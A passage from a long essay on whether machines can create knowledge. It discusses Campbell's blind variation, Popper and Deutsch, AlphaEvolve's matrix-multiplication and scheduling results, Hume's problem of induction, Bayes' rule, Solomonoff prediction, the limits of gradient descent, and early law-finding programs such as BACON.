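The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that cats, genes and scientists all gain knowledge in fundamentally the same way. In a 1960 paper he called the process blind variation and selective retention. It needs a way to produce variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. *Campbell's Evolutionary Epistemology*, from The Theory of Anything, recounts that he meant this to explain "all increases in fit of system to environment".

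Campbell called a search "blind" if it is made without foresight of what it will find, so a blind search can be systematic rather than random. A ship's radar beam, for example, sweeps the horizon in a regular circle, going out in every direction whether or not there are rocks there. The echoes then select among those directions, so the ship doesn't have to hit rocks to find them. Campbell thought that people do something similar when they try out ideas on a mental picture of the world and keep the ones that work. When experts appear to guess better than chance, he argued, they are using knowledge that somebody first gained by blind trials, and they guess blindly again wherever that knowledge runs out.

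It is hard to see what could count against this answer. When guesses succeed too often for luck, a defender can credit earlier knowledge and call the rest of the guessing blind. That makes the thesis rather easy to vary, which Deutsch himself considers a fault in an explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* separates two projects that Campbell combined. One explains how brains and senses evolved, and the other uses evolutionary ideas to analyse how human knowledge grows. Someone can accept that evolution produced the brain and still deny that the brain works by blind variation, as Deutsch roughly does. He agrees that thought needs variation and selection, but he thinks people construct their variants on purpose, to solve a problem they have understood. Nielson and Johansen (2025), in *Campbell vs Deutsch*, describe the wider disagreement as one over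 whether knowledge growth happens everywhere in small steps or is rare and open-ended.

Popper's view falls between them. He wrote that the amoeba and Einstein both proceed by trial and error, but that Einstein looks for his errors deliberately. Because Einstein puts his theories into words, other people can criticise them, and a theory can be eliminated without its author dying. Nielson, comparing Popper and Campbell on The Theory of Anything, thinks Popper mostly endorsed Campbell's evolutionary view, but asks whether a Popperian conjecture is really the same as a blind variation. In his 1974 reply to Campbell, Popper said that the blindness is only relative and starts where past knowledge ends. This leaves a lot of room for informed guessing, and it makes criticism, rather than the way ideas are produced, the main difference between people and amoebas.

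### Popperians who think machines create knowledge

Nielson accepts Popper and has learned a great deal from Deutsch. According to *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks": A Decade Later*, the essay *Creative Blocks* led him to return to university for a master's degree in AI. But he doubts that natural selection and human minds are the only sources of knowledge. In *Counter Examples To Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge?* he considers machine learning, animal behaviour, robots and the immune system as possible exceptions.

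The immune system is a particularly good example. When a new virus infects someone, certain white blood cells multiply and mutate the genes for their antibodies. The cells whose antibodies bind best to the virus multiply most, and within weeks the body is making antibodies that fit it closely. The person did not inherit this knowledge, and no mind contained it. A defender of Deutsch could answer that this is Darwinian evolution taking place inside a body. But then evolution inside a computer should count as well, unless the programmer supplied the knowledge.

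Machine learning raises a harder problem, because it doesn't obviously use blind variation. Gradient descent, the method that trains language models, calculates each change to the network instead of guessing it. On The Theory of Anything, Nielson used it to test Campbell's claim that every expansion of knowledge requires variation and selection. If gradient descent creates knowledge without blind variation, Campbell's claim is false. If it derives knowledge directly from data, Popper was wrong to reject induction. Both positions can be kept by denying that a trained network contains any knowledge, but then we need another word for whatever lets it recognise a face. Nielson concluded that machine learning raises problems philosophers haven't yet solved. Campbell could perhaps say that gradient descent is a shortcut that mathematicians discovered by trial and error. This would explain where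 the method came from, but not where the network's knowledge of faces came from.

### The walking robot

Deutsch doubts that even artificial evolution, which copies Darwin's process on purpose, has ever created knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes a graduate student who wants a robot to evolve the ability to walk. Random machine code would almost never move the robot's legs in a useful way, so the student writes a language of subroutines for controlling the legs. The computer then varies programs in this language, tests them in a simulation, and keeps those that get the robot furthest. After many generations the robot walks. The student credits evolution, but Deutsch suspects that the knowledge of walking was already in the design of the robot and its language, and that the computer's search only filled in some details.

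Deutsch proposes a test without the student. It starts with a robot that was built for a practical job and already has working legs. The experimenter replaces the program in its existing processor with random numbers, then introduces mutations using the kinds of error such processors make anyway, at any rate and in any number of simulations. Deutsch says that if the robot ever walks better than it did at the start, he is mistaken, and that if it keeps improving after that, he is very much mistaken.

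People who work on artificial evolution tend to disagree with Deutsch. Gary Cziko, who defends a view close to Campbell's, titled a section of his chapter *Evolutionary Computing* "The Computer Can Know More than the Programmer". In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Lehman, Clune, Misevic and many colleagues collected first-hand accounts of programs that surprised their makers. In one, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible, and they assumed that some contact was necessary. But in the gait that evolved, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Surprise alone doesn't refute Deutsch, because the designers' knowledge of legs and joints may have had more reach than they realised.

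An experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex is better evidence because it comes close to Deutsch's conditions. In 1996 Thompson took a commercial chip whose circuits users can rewire by setting its configuration bits. He started with random settings for 1,800 of these bits and selected for circuits that could tell a low tone from a high one. After a few thousand generations he had a circuit that did this perfectly, although he had given it no clock and no components suited to the job. The circuit also depended on parts of the chip that had no wired connection to the output. Thompson chose the goal, but Deutsch's test also needs someone to measure how well the robot walks, and the circuit did keep improving. It worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, so it had little reach, as one would expect of evolved knowledge, but it seems wrong to say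 that it contained no knowledge.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Since 2023, researchers have replaced random mutation with a language model. Google DeepMind's FunSearch evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines, using millions of samples from a small model. One of these functions built a larger "cap set" in eight dimensions than anyone had known, which is a collection of grid points with no three in a line. In May 2025 the company announced a successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in detail. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate a score. The system then repeats four steps:

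1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with some other programs that might suggest ideas, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background from the user.
2. A language model proposes changes to the parent. The original system used two Gemini models, a fast one for producing many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program. It can begin with easy tests, so that bad candidates waste little time.
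4. The program goes into the database with its scores. Later prompts draw on good programs but also on varied ones, so the search doesn't settle too early on one design.

Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks then gives 7 × 7 = 49. A method of this kind computes each entry of the product C from the entries of A and B as

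Cₖ = Σᵣ wᵣₖ (Σᵢ uᵣᵢ Aᵢ)(Σⱼ vᵣⱼ Bⱼ)

where r runs from 1 to R. Each value of r costs one multiplication, so the problem is to find weights u, v and w that make the formula exactly right with R as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a solution with R = 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Larger matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly, so the saving compounds: the number of multiplications for n × n matrices grows as about n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. There were already methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but they do not work on blocks in this way, or they apply only to a special arithmetic with two numbers.

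AlphaEvolve searched for the weights indirectly, by evolving a program that looks for them. The first version of the program used standard gradient descent. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points, rounded the resulting weights to whole or half numbers so that it could check them exactly, and scored the program by the lowest R it reached and how often it reached that value. Over 15 successive mutations, the language model changed the optimiser, the starting weights and the loss, for example by adding random noise and a penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

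Google also applied it to its own computing, with the following results:

| Task | What people fixed | What the search found | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | A simulator with past workloads, and the existing rule as a start | A short scoring formula | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Splitting up matrix products when training Gemini | The mathematics of the operation, typical inputs, running time as the score | A rule for choosing block sizes | Operation 23% faster on average, training time down 1% |
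| Running the attention step of a language model | Reference code to check against, running time as the score | Changes to code written by a compiler | Main step 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a Google chip | A working circuit, with area and power as scores | Removal of unnecessary bits | Other design tools independently found the same saving |

AlphaEvolve's formula for data centres gives each machine a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that a job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If the job would use half of each, the score is −3. If it would use 10% of the processing power and 90% of the memory, the score is about −10, although c + m is the same. So the formula avoids machines where the job would use up one resource and leave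 the other free but unusable. This explains why the formula works, but the explanation isn't part of the formula. People can supply it because AlphaEvolve returned readable code, which was one reason Google preferred this approach to training a neural network for the task.

### Dividing the credit

AlphaEvolve falls far short of the conditions of Deutsch's test. A language model trained on human writing proposes every change, and it often includes a reason. In the evolved matrix code, for instance, it wrote a comment that smaller starting weights would encourage solutions with fewer multiplications. These variants look more like informed conjectures than mutations, but selection resembles a farmer's breeding programme, with a goal that the search cannot change.

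AlphaEvolve may still have created knowledge, because failing to meet the conditions means only that this test cannot rule out a human source. Nobody knew the 48-multiplication method before, so nobody could have built the complete method into the system. Deutsch could say that existing human knowledge of optimisation had more reach than people had noticed. But much of human mathematics also comes from applying what others already knew, and he does not deny mathematicians credit for it.

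Whoever chooses the goal doesn't supply all the knowledge either. A farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk ends up with a herd whose genes contain knowledge about making milk that the farmer lacks. AlphaEvolve's evaluator could check that a method was correct and count its multiplications, but it contained no hint of how to get from 49 to 48. Deutsch told Patel that if an automated trading machine made a fortune, the value would lie in the inventor's idea of how to search for trades. When Patel brought up AlphaZero, which learned Go from almost nothing, Deutsch accepted that a machine might figure things out for itself in chess, though not in the economy. Matrix multiplication is much closer to chess than to the economy, because its rules are fixed and a computer can check the result.

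People contribute more than the score. Novikov and colleagues asked in the prompt for weights close to whole numbers, so the model's added penalty for other weights was partly their idea. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to state them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a later study of 67 problems, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) still describe the evaluator as something the user typically provides. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

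Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, measured how much such help can matter. On a problem about uncertainty inequalities, where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. Every method they tried then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. They also tested ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on packing circles into a square. It reached the best known result in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

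The evolutionary loop may matter less than its name suggests. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with asking a model for many programs and keeping the best, using the same $20 budget and family of models. Plain sampling did at least as well on four of nine problems. A version that showed the model some earlier programs that had run, without favouring the best, did at least as well on six. This suggests that much of the knowledge in the results comes from the language model and the problem statement. But Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on two hard problems when they turned evolution off. One was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, whereas none of the $20 runs got past 438. Budgets and hints differed, but accumulating improvements probably matters on problems like this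 one.

Later systems have made the method widely available. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeEvolve* that their open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Open systems also let researchers see what happens during a run. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems. The most common edits adjusted numbers, although changes to a program's structure were among the most likely to raise its score. When the researchers took programs from the middle of a run and used a standard tuning method to adjust only their numbers, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the best score from the whole run. Much of the later "evolution" in these runs was therefore adjusting numbers, roughly what Deutsch suspected of the walking robot.

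The models also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines of code they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. Some of this is probably harmless, since a common line can be useful again in a new place. But the share grew during almost every run, as if a scientist kept proposing ideas that had already failed.

High scores did not always carry over to new cases, either. Pelleriti and colleagues checked programs written for programming contest problems against hidden tests that the search had not used. On at least 30% of the problems, two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests despite better scores on the visible ones, because their programs had adapted to the visible tests much as the birds adapted to their island.

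AlphaEvolve's matrix method had more reach, but people had to discover it. The original version needed complex numbers even when the matrices contained only ordinary ones. A month later, mathematicians removed this requirement in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). The problem has symmetries, which are changes of coordinates that keep a method correct and leave the number of multiplications the same. The mathematicians found one that turned all the complex weights into fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) has since improved the method's numerical accuracy. The mathematicians could build on AlphaEvolve's working weights because they knew which changes would keep the method correct.

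## Whether learning from data can yield a new theory

Gradient descent calculates a network's parameters from its training data, but Popper denied that anyone can derive a theory from data. If he was right, either a trained network contains no theories or its theories came from something other than the data. His view starts from a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in 1739.

### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

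Hume argued that observations never imply a general law. Every January on record in Athens may have been cold, but it doesn't follow that the next one will be. People usually justify such predictions by assuming that nature is regular. Their evidence is that nature has been regular so far, but relying on that evidence assumes the very thing in question. Bertrand Russell concluded that science rests on a principle of induction that experience cannot support. Popper thought science doesn't need this principle, because scientists guess their theories first and use observations only to eliminate wrong guesses.

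Popper's colleague David Miller argues in *Machine Guessing* that even if nature is regular, an observation doesn't show which regularity it belongs to. Suppose one of Thorndike's cats presses a lever with its left paw and the box opens. The cat could generalise about levers, left paws or that corner of the box. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with emeralds. Call an emerald "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first generalisation predicts that the next one will be green and the second that it will be blue. Miller thinks animals inherit an expectation that there is some regularity and then have to guess which.

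People who design learning programs have reached a similar conclusion. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. Miller would call these assumptions guesses. In his view, a learning machine applies a procedure that somebody guessed would suit the task, so machine learning does not solve Hume's problem.

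He seems to be right about justification. But where a theory came from is a separate question from whether it is justified, and it matters more for AI. If guesses can come from any source, they could come from a training program. Miller adopts the convention that inferences follow rules and guesses don't, so a deterministic program would never guess. Deutsch can't exclude machines for this reason, since he allows that an AGI could be deterministic.

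### Bayes' rule and the missing theory

Many statisticians and AI researchers describe learning from evidence with Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is how strongly someone believes theory H before seeing evidence E, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the theories under consideration, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

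Imagine an ancient scholar who has three theories of winter and hears from a traveller that January is warm in the far south. Travellers sometimes make things up, so the scholar thinks there is a 1% chance of hearing this even if January is cold everywhere.

| Theory | Belief before | Chance of the report if true | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeter's grief cools the whole Earth | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 8% |
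| The whole Earth is further from the sun in January | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 9% |
| Demeter sends the warmth south | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 83% |

The products add up to 0.0545, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The patched myth rises from 5% to 83%, and a second, independent report would take it to 99.8%. The tilt of the Earth's axis isn't on the list, so its probability is zero and stays zero whatever the travellers report. The scholar could reserve some belief for "none of the above", but that hypothesis doesn't imply a probability for the report, so the rule gives no number to multiply that belief by.

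Deutsch makes this objection about learning by imitation. Someone watching a stranger at work can use Bayes' rule to choose among or fine-tune guesses about what the stranger is trying to do, but the guesses have to come from somewhere else. Most Bayesians could accept this. Sterkenburg describes the standard view that a person's starting beliefs are assumptions nobody can justify absolutely. If the scholar later thinks of the tilt, he has to go back and take some belief away from the other theories, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much.

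### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper also denied that evidence gives inductive support to the theories already on the list. Popper and Miller (1983) gave a short argument for this in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. They measured the support that evidence e gives a hypothesis h by how much e raises the probability of h, P(h | e) − P(h).

Let h be "there will be frost tonight" and e be "the sky is clear", with probabilities that Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, uses for an abstract example:

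| | Clear | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| No frost | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The probability of frost is 0.5 before anyone looks at the sky. On a clear night it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the clear sky supports frost by 0.1. Popper and Miller divide the hypothesis into two statements, "frost or a clear sky" and "frost or a cloudy sky", which together are equivalent to "frost". The clear sky makes the first statement certain, so its probability rises from 0.7 to 1. The probability of the second falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because the clear sky rules out the nights on which it would have been true just because of clouds. The two changes, +0.3 and −0.2, add up to the original 0.1. In general:

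P(h | e) − P(h) = [1 − P(h or e)] − [1 − P(e)] × [1 − P(h | e)]

Neither bracketed term can be negative, so the evidence never raises the probability of the second statement. Popper and Miller regard the first statement as the part of the hypothesis that follows logically from the evidence, and the second as everything that goes beyond the evidence. If they are right, evidence never supports anything that goes beyond it.

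The standard reply is that "frost or a cloudy sky" doesn't contain everything that goes beyond the evidence. A forecast of frost goes beyond the observation that the sky is clear, but it doesn't follow from "frost or a cloudy sky" alone, which would also be true on a mild, cloudy night. According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, philosophers have almost uniformly rejected this step for that reason. Popper and Miller answered by challenging their critics to describe the excess content better.

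Eells disputes a different step. He keeps the two figures for clear nights but changes those for cloudy nights to 0.4 with frost and 0.1 without. A clear sky now lowers the probability of frost from 0.7 to 0.6. The second statement loses 0.2 as before, but the first gains 0.1 instead of 0.3. The logical relations between the statements are the same in both examples, so logic alone can't explain the difference. Eells concludes that the first term also includes inductive support.

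These replies are convincing. Even if the proof had worked, it would have been about support for hypotheses already stated, so it would not have shown that a machine can't produce a new one.

### Solomonoff's list of every program

The scholar's problem was a short list. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that starts with every theory a computer can express. It encodes observations as a string of 0s and 1s and treats each program that prints a string as a theory of how the string continues. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the formula. The starting probability of a string x is

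M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and length is in bits. If a program already prints x, longer programs that merely add something to the end of it don't count separately. Roughly, M(x) is the chance of getting x by tossing a coin to choose each bit of the program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the method favours short programs.

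Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. Neth considers two programs that would print this. One prints zeros for ever, and the other prints ten zeros and then ones for ever. If their lengths are 20 and 30 bits and we ignore all other programs, their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−30), a ratio of 1,024 to 1. The probability that the next bit is zero is then 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next bit is one, the first program is wrong and the second gets all the weight. Nobody has to think of the second program at that point, because it had a probability of about 0.1% from the start.

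That mistake is the predictor's last. Its loss, −log₂ p, is about 10 bits on the surprising bit and zero afterwards. Sterkenburg proves more generally that, on any sequence, the total loss of such a mixture exceeds that of any theory in it by at most −log₂ of the theory's starting weight. In Solomonoff's full scheme, a predictor not given the 30-bit program in advance would lose at most 30 bits more than one that used it from the start, however long the sequence. Developers train language models with this same loss, which is one reason researchers often bring up Solomonoff's method when they try to explain deep learning.

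Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the method solves the problem of theories that start at zero probability and can never rise. The tilted axis would be on the list, as part of a program that calculates the sun's height for each day and latitude. They admit that other methods may do better on short sequences. The biggest drawback, they say, is that no computer can carry out the calculation.

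### Objections to the universal list

Some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them. So no computer can work out exactly which programs belong in the sum. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that any predictor a computer can run, whether or not it uses Solomonoff's formula, fails on some sequence that a computer can produce. At each step of this sequence, the next bit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least a half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct next bit a probability above a half. For a predictor that always gives 50%, the sequence is all zeros. A more sophisticated predictor detects that pattern but fails on another.

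So no computable method can learn every computable pattern. If Deutsch is right that a computer could reproduce a human brain, this result applies to people too, at least when they predict by a fixed method. It gives no reason to think that people can find theories that machines can't.

The choice of programming language causes a different problem. In a language with a short built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones", the second program could be the 20-bit one. After ten zeros, the predictor would then assign a 99.9% probability to the next bit being one. This is Goodman's puzzle again, with "grue" as a basic word of the language. Defenders reply that a program in one language can run in another through an interpreter of fixed length. The predictions based on the two languages almost always converge as data accumulate. But the interpreter can be arbitrarily long, so convergence might take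 too long to be of practical use.

Defenders also respond to the computability problem by proposing approximations. For example, a computer could stop looking for shorter programs after a fixed time. Neth shows that the two replies conflict. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. They may then never agree, and the same evidence could drive them further apart.

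Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs contributes much to the method's reliability. The method is reliable in the long run because it gives every theory some weight, and many other ways of distributing the weight would have the same effect. So the mathematics doesn't show that simpler theories are more likely to be true. This gives some support to Deutsch, who rejects simplicity as the mark of a good explanation.

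His better objection is that a theory can be on the list without anyone having found it. Solomonoff's definition assumes that somebody has already done the search. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, strings of 100 bits. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years, and a program for general relativity would surely be longer than 100 bits.

Understanding requires a step beyond prediction. The predictor outputs a weighted sum of forecasts. A program that calculates the sun's height from the Earth's tilted axis adds to that sum in the same way as one that repeats a stored table of heights every year. To learn that the axis is tilted, someone would have to take the first program out of the sum and work out what its variables stand for. The program's length may help, since a short program that reproduces a lot of data has few details to change. *Applying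 Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) suggests measuring one kind of variability in an explanation by the length of the shortest program, and another by the size of the "Rashomon set", the set of models that fit the data about equally well.

### What gradient descent searches

A neural network's training program follows a single path from a random starting point, rather than comparing a list of theories. It never tries the vast majority of possible parameter settings, which makes the search feasible, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the best theory the network could express.

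Popper's followers, such as Miller, have a good answer available to the objection that gradient descent learns more from data than they allow. Miller writes that all experience can impart is "that a mistake has been made", yet the gradient gives, for each of billions of parameters, the direction of change that would reduce the mistake. But the gradient depends on the network's structure, its current parameters and the developers' choice of loss, as well as on the data. Given all of those, calculating it is pure deduction. On this reading, the random starting point and the design are guesses, and the data only correct them. This would resolve Bruce Nielson's dilemma about gradient descent without appealing to induction, but it requires admitting that a machine can end up with knowledge through a mechanical process of guessing and correction.

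Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, agrees with Deutsch and tries to specify what such a process lacks. Once engineers fix a network's architecture, its set of tokens and its maximum input length, they have also fixed the set of functions it can compute. Training on text, people's ratings or practice tasks selects a function from this set but never enlarges the set. Letting the trained model work longer on a question only changes how it samples from the function it already has. Thomas compares such a model to a pocket calculator, whose circuits contain knowledge but can't gain any. He thinks a general intelligence must be able to notice that its set of hypotheses is inadequate and change it by introducing new variables and mechanisms.

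The premise is true, but a fixed set can still be very rich. Solomonoff's list is also fixed, and it contains every computable theory. A human brain has a fixed basic design too, at least over the time it takes to invent a theory. Whether learning can yield a new theory depends on whether the set includes theories nobody has thought of, and whether training can reach them.

Thomas also allows that adding an external memory would change the set, though he counts this as the engineers' work. In AlphaEvolve, language models wrote a program for finding matrix methods, and a computer ran it. The program found a method that the models might never have produced directly. When a model can write programs, run them and read the results, we can infer little from the limits of its own parameters about which theories it can state.

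Thomas's argument about causes is stronger. Suppose a network learns that storms follow when a barometer falls. The same records would fit a world where low readings cause storms, one where approaching storms cause low readings, or one where something else causes both. But these worlds differ in what would happen if someone pushed the needle down by hand. Observations alone, however many there are, can't generally settle which is right, so a learner needs either experiments or assumptions about causes. Thomas summarizes this as "Bayes reweights; do(·) rewires", where "do" stands for an intervention such as pushing the needle.

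This is a serious limit on a model that learns only from measurements. The implications for language models are less clear, because their training text includes reports of many experiments and people's explanations of them. An agent can also run its own experiments, but it would still have to guess which intervention was worth trying, as a scientist does.

Thomas separately argues that language models often seem to create knowledge in conversation because the person asks searching questions, points out errors and brings in facts from elsewhere, then keeps the successful exchanges and forgets the rest. Published transcripts then make the model look more creative than it was. The model's parameters don't change, so any lasting insight is in the person's head or notes. This explanation is probably true of many impressive conversations, but it doesn't apply to a system that proposes ideas, tests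 them and stores the successes without human involvement.

One can accept almost all of Popper's philosophy and still dispute Deutsch's verdict that AI research has made no progress towards AGI. Fallibilism, the view that any of our knowledge may turn out to be wrong, makes an artificial agent easier to build, because the agent doesn't have to prove that its model of the world is right before using it. It can start with a poor model and repair it when it fails. Engineers have made a lot of progress on machines that do this. Deutsch could reply that these machines repair only predictions, not explanations, but that is a claim about what the models contain, and the rejection of induction doesn't establish it.

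### Could gradient descent have found general relativity?

On his podcast in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel discussed a thought experiment with the physicist Michael Nielsen. Patel imagined that people had deep learning in 1500, before modern astronomy, and trained a network on the positions of the planets. If they examined its parameters to see what it had learned, he expected them to find epicycles, the small circles that Ptolemy had added to the planets' main circles to make his Earth-centred system fit. With better data, he thought, they would just find more epicycles.

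Nielsen thought people could push the network further by repeatedly requiring a simpler version that kept most of the accuracy. The complicated model would serve as scaffolding for the simpler ones. Patel doubted that this would lead from Ptolemy's model to Copernicus's, because at some point the Earth and the sun have to change places, and that swap doesn't immediately make the predictions more accurate. Gradient descent follows small changes that lower the loss, so nothing would lead it to make such a jump.

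The move from Newton to Einstein looks even harder, because data didn't prompt it. As Nielsen told the story, Einstein saw a contradiction between two theories. Special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, so one could use it to send signals faster than light and even into the past. Einstein tried simple repairs first, and most of them failed. He then went through several ugly intermediate versions before reaching a theory that looks simple and beautiful.

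A network trained on planetary positions would never encounter this contradiction. It might detect Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century, but it could fit them by adjusting the rate at which Mercury's orbit turns. That adjustment would give excellent forecasts for Mercury but no information about anything else. General relativity gives the 43 arcseconds with no adjustable parameter for Mercury, and it also implies that starlight bends as it passes the sun.

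Nielsen and Patel also discussed cases in which fitting the data would have been misleading. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They made the same guess about Mercury's orbit and named the planet Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Nobody could have known in advance which anomaly was caused by an unknown planet and which required a new theory of gravity. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so their weights should be whole numbers. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5, and better measurements gave 35.46, which was further from a simple fraction. Scientists took about a century to discover that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights. A program that rewarded only accuracy would have dropped Prout's idea long before then.

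Patel concluded that AI would need many separate research programmes, each starting with its own biases and kept going for a long time. Nielsen agreed that this diversity is essential. Their argument does not require the researchers to be human.

Nielsen was also more open than Patel to the idea that a trained network could be a source of explanations. He described three ways to think about AlphaFold. It may not be an explanation at all, because a good explanation should have few adjustable numbers. It may contain many small explanations that people could extract, as chess players seem to have learned strategies from AlphaZero. Or it may be a new kind of object that scientists can work with even though they can't read it, much as computers let mathematicians work with equations 100 pages long. He pointed out that most of the effort behind AlphaFold went into measuring some 180,000 protein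 structures, at a cost of several billion dollars.

Patel's thought experiment is persuasive about a network that learns only from positions in the sky, but Einstein didn't learn physics that way. He had read other people's theories, and he worked on the conflicts between them. A language model trained on physics books has both Newton's theory and special relativity in its data, and it can compare them when it reasons in writing. If such a model found a new theory of gravity, gradient descent would have produced the reasoner that found it, just as natural selection produced the brain that discovered general relativity. Arguments about induction don't settle whether gradient descent can produce such a reasoner, which is a question about what trained models can do.

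## Tests of whether AI models find the laws behind their data

Programs found laws of physics in tables of numbers decades before anyone trained a language model. The best known is BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s. As King describes it, BACON searched for formulas using rules of thumb, such as looking for ratios and products that stay constant. It rediscovered several famous laws, including Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit.

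Three rules are enough to find this law. If two quantities rise together, the program calculates their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it calculates their product. If a quantity has the same value in every row, the program reports a law. The table shows these rules applied to six planets, with the distance D in multiples of the Earth's distance and the period P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
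|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which is 1.00 for every planet. Kepler began looking for such a relation in the 1590s and found it in 1618.

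But Kepler didn't start with this table. Planets also have colours, sizes and moons, and somebody had to choose to compare distance and period. The distances are measured from the sun, so the table depends on the move from Ptolemy's model to Copernicus's, which Patel doubted a network could make. People also chose the operations and supplied clean figures. King says inventing concepts the designers never specified is still unsolved.

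Kepler's law doesn't explain anything either. For Jupiter's moons, D³/P² is about 0.00095, compared with 1 for the planets. BACON could only have recorded this as another constant. Newton's theory explains both numbers, because it makes the constant proportional to the mass of the central body, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass.

BACON's successors use symbolic regression, which combines variables, numbers and operations into formulas and looks for a short one that fits the data well. According to BBC Science Focus, a program at Cornell University recovered Newton's second law from a swinging pendulum in 2009, and in 2018 MIT's "AI physicist" worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from a bouncing ball. The magazine suggests a program could find E = mc² in the same way if someone simulated a world in which objects seem to gain mass with speed. But the programmers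 would need Einstein's theory to build that world.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a network that, unlike symbolic regression, had to find the right variables itself. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position as if it were the next word. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

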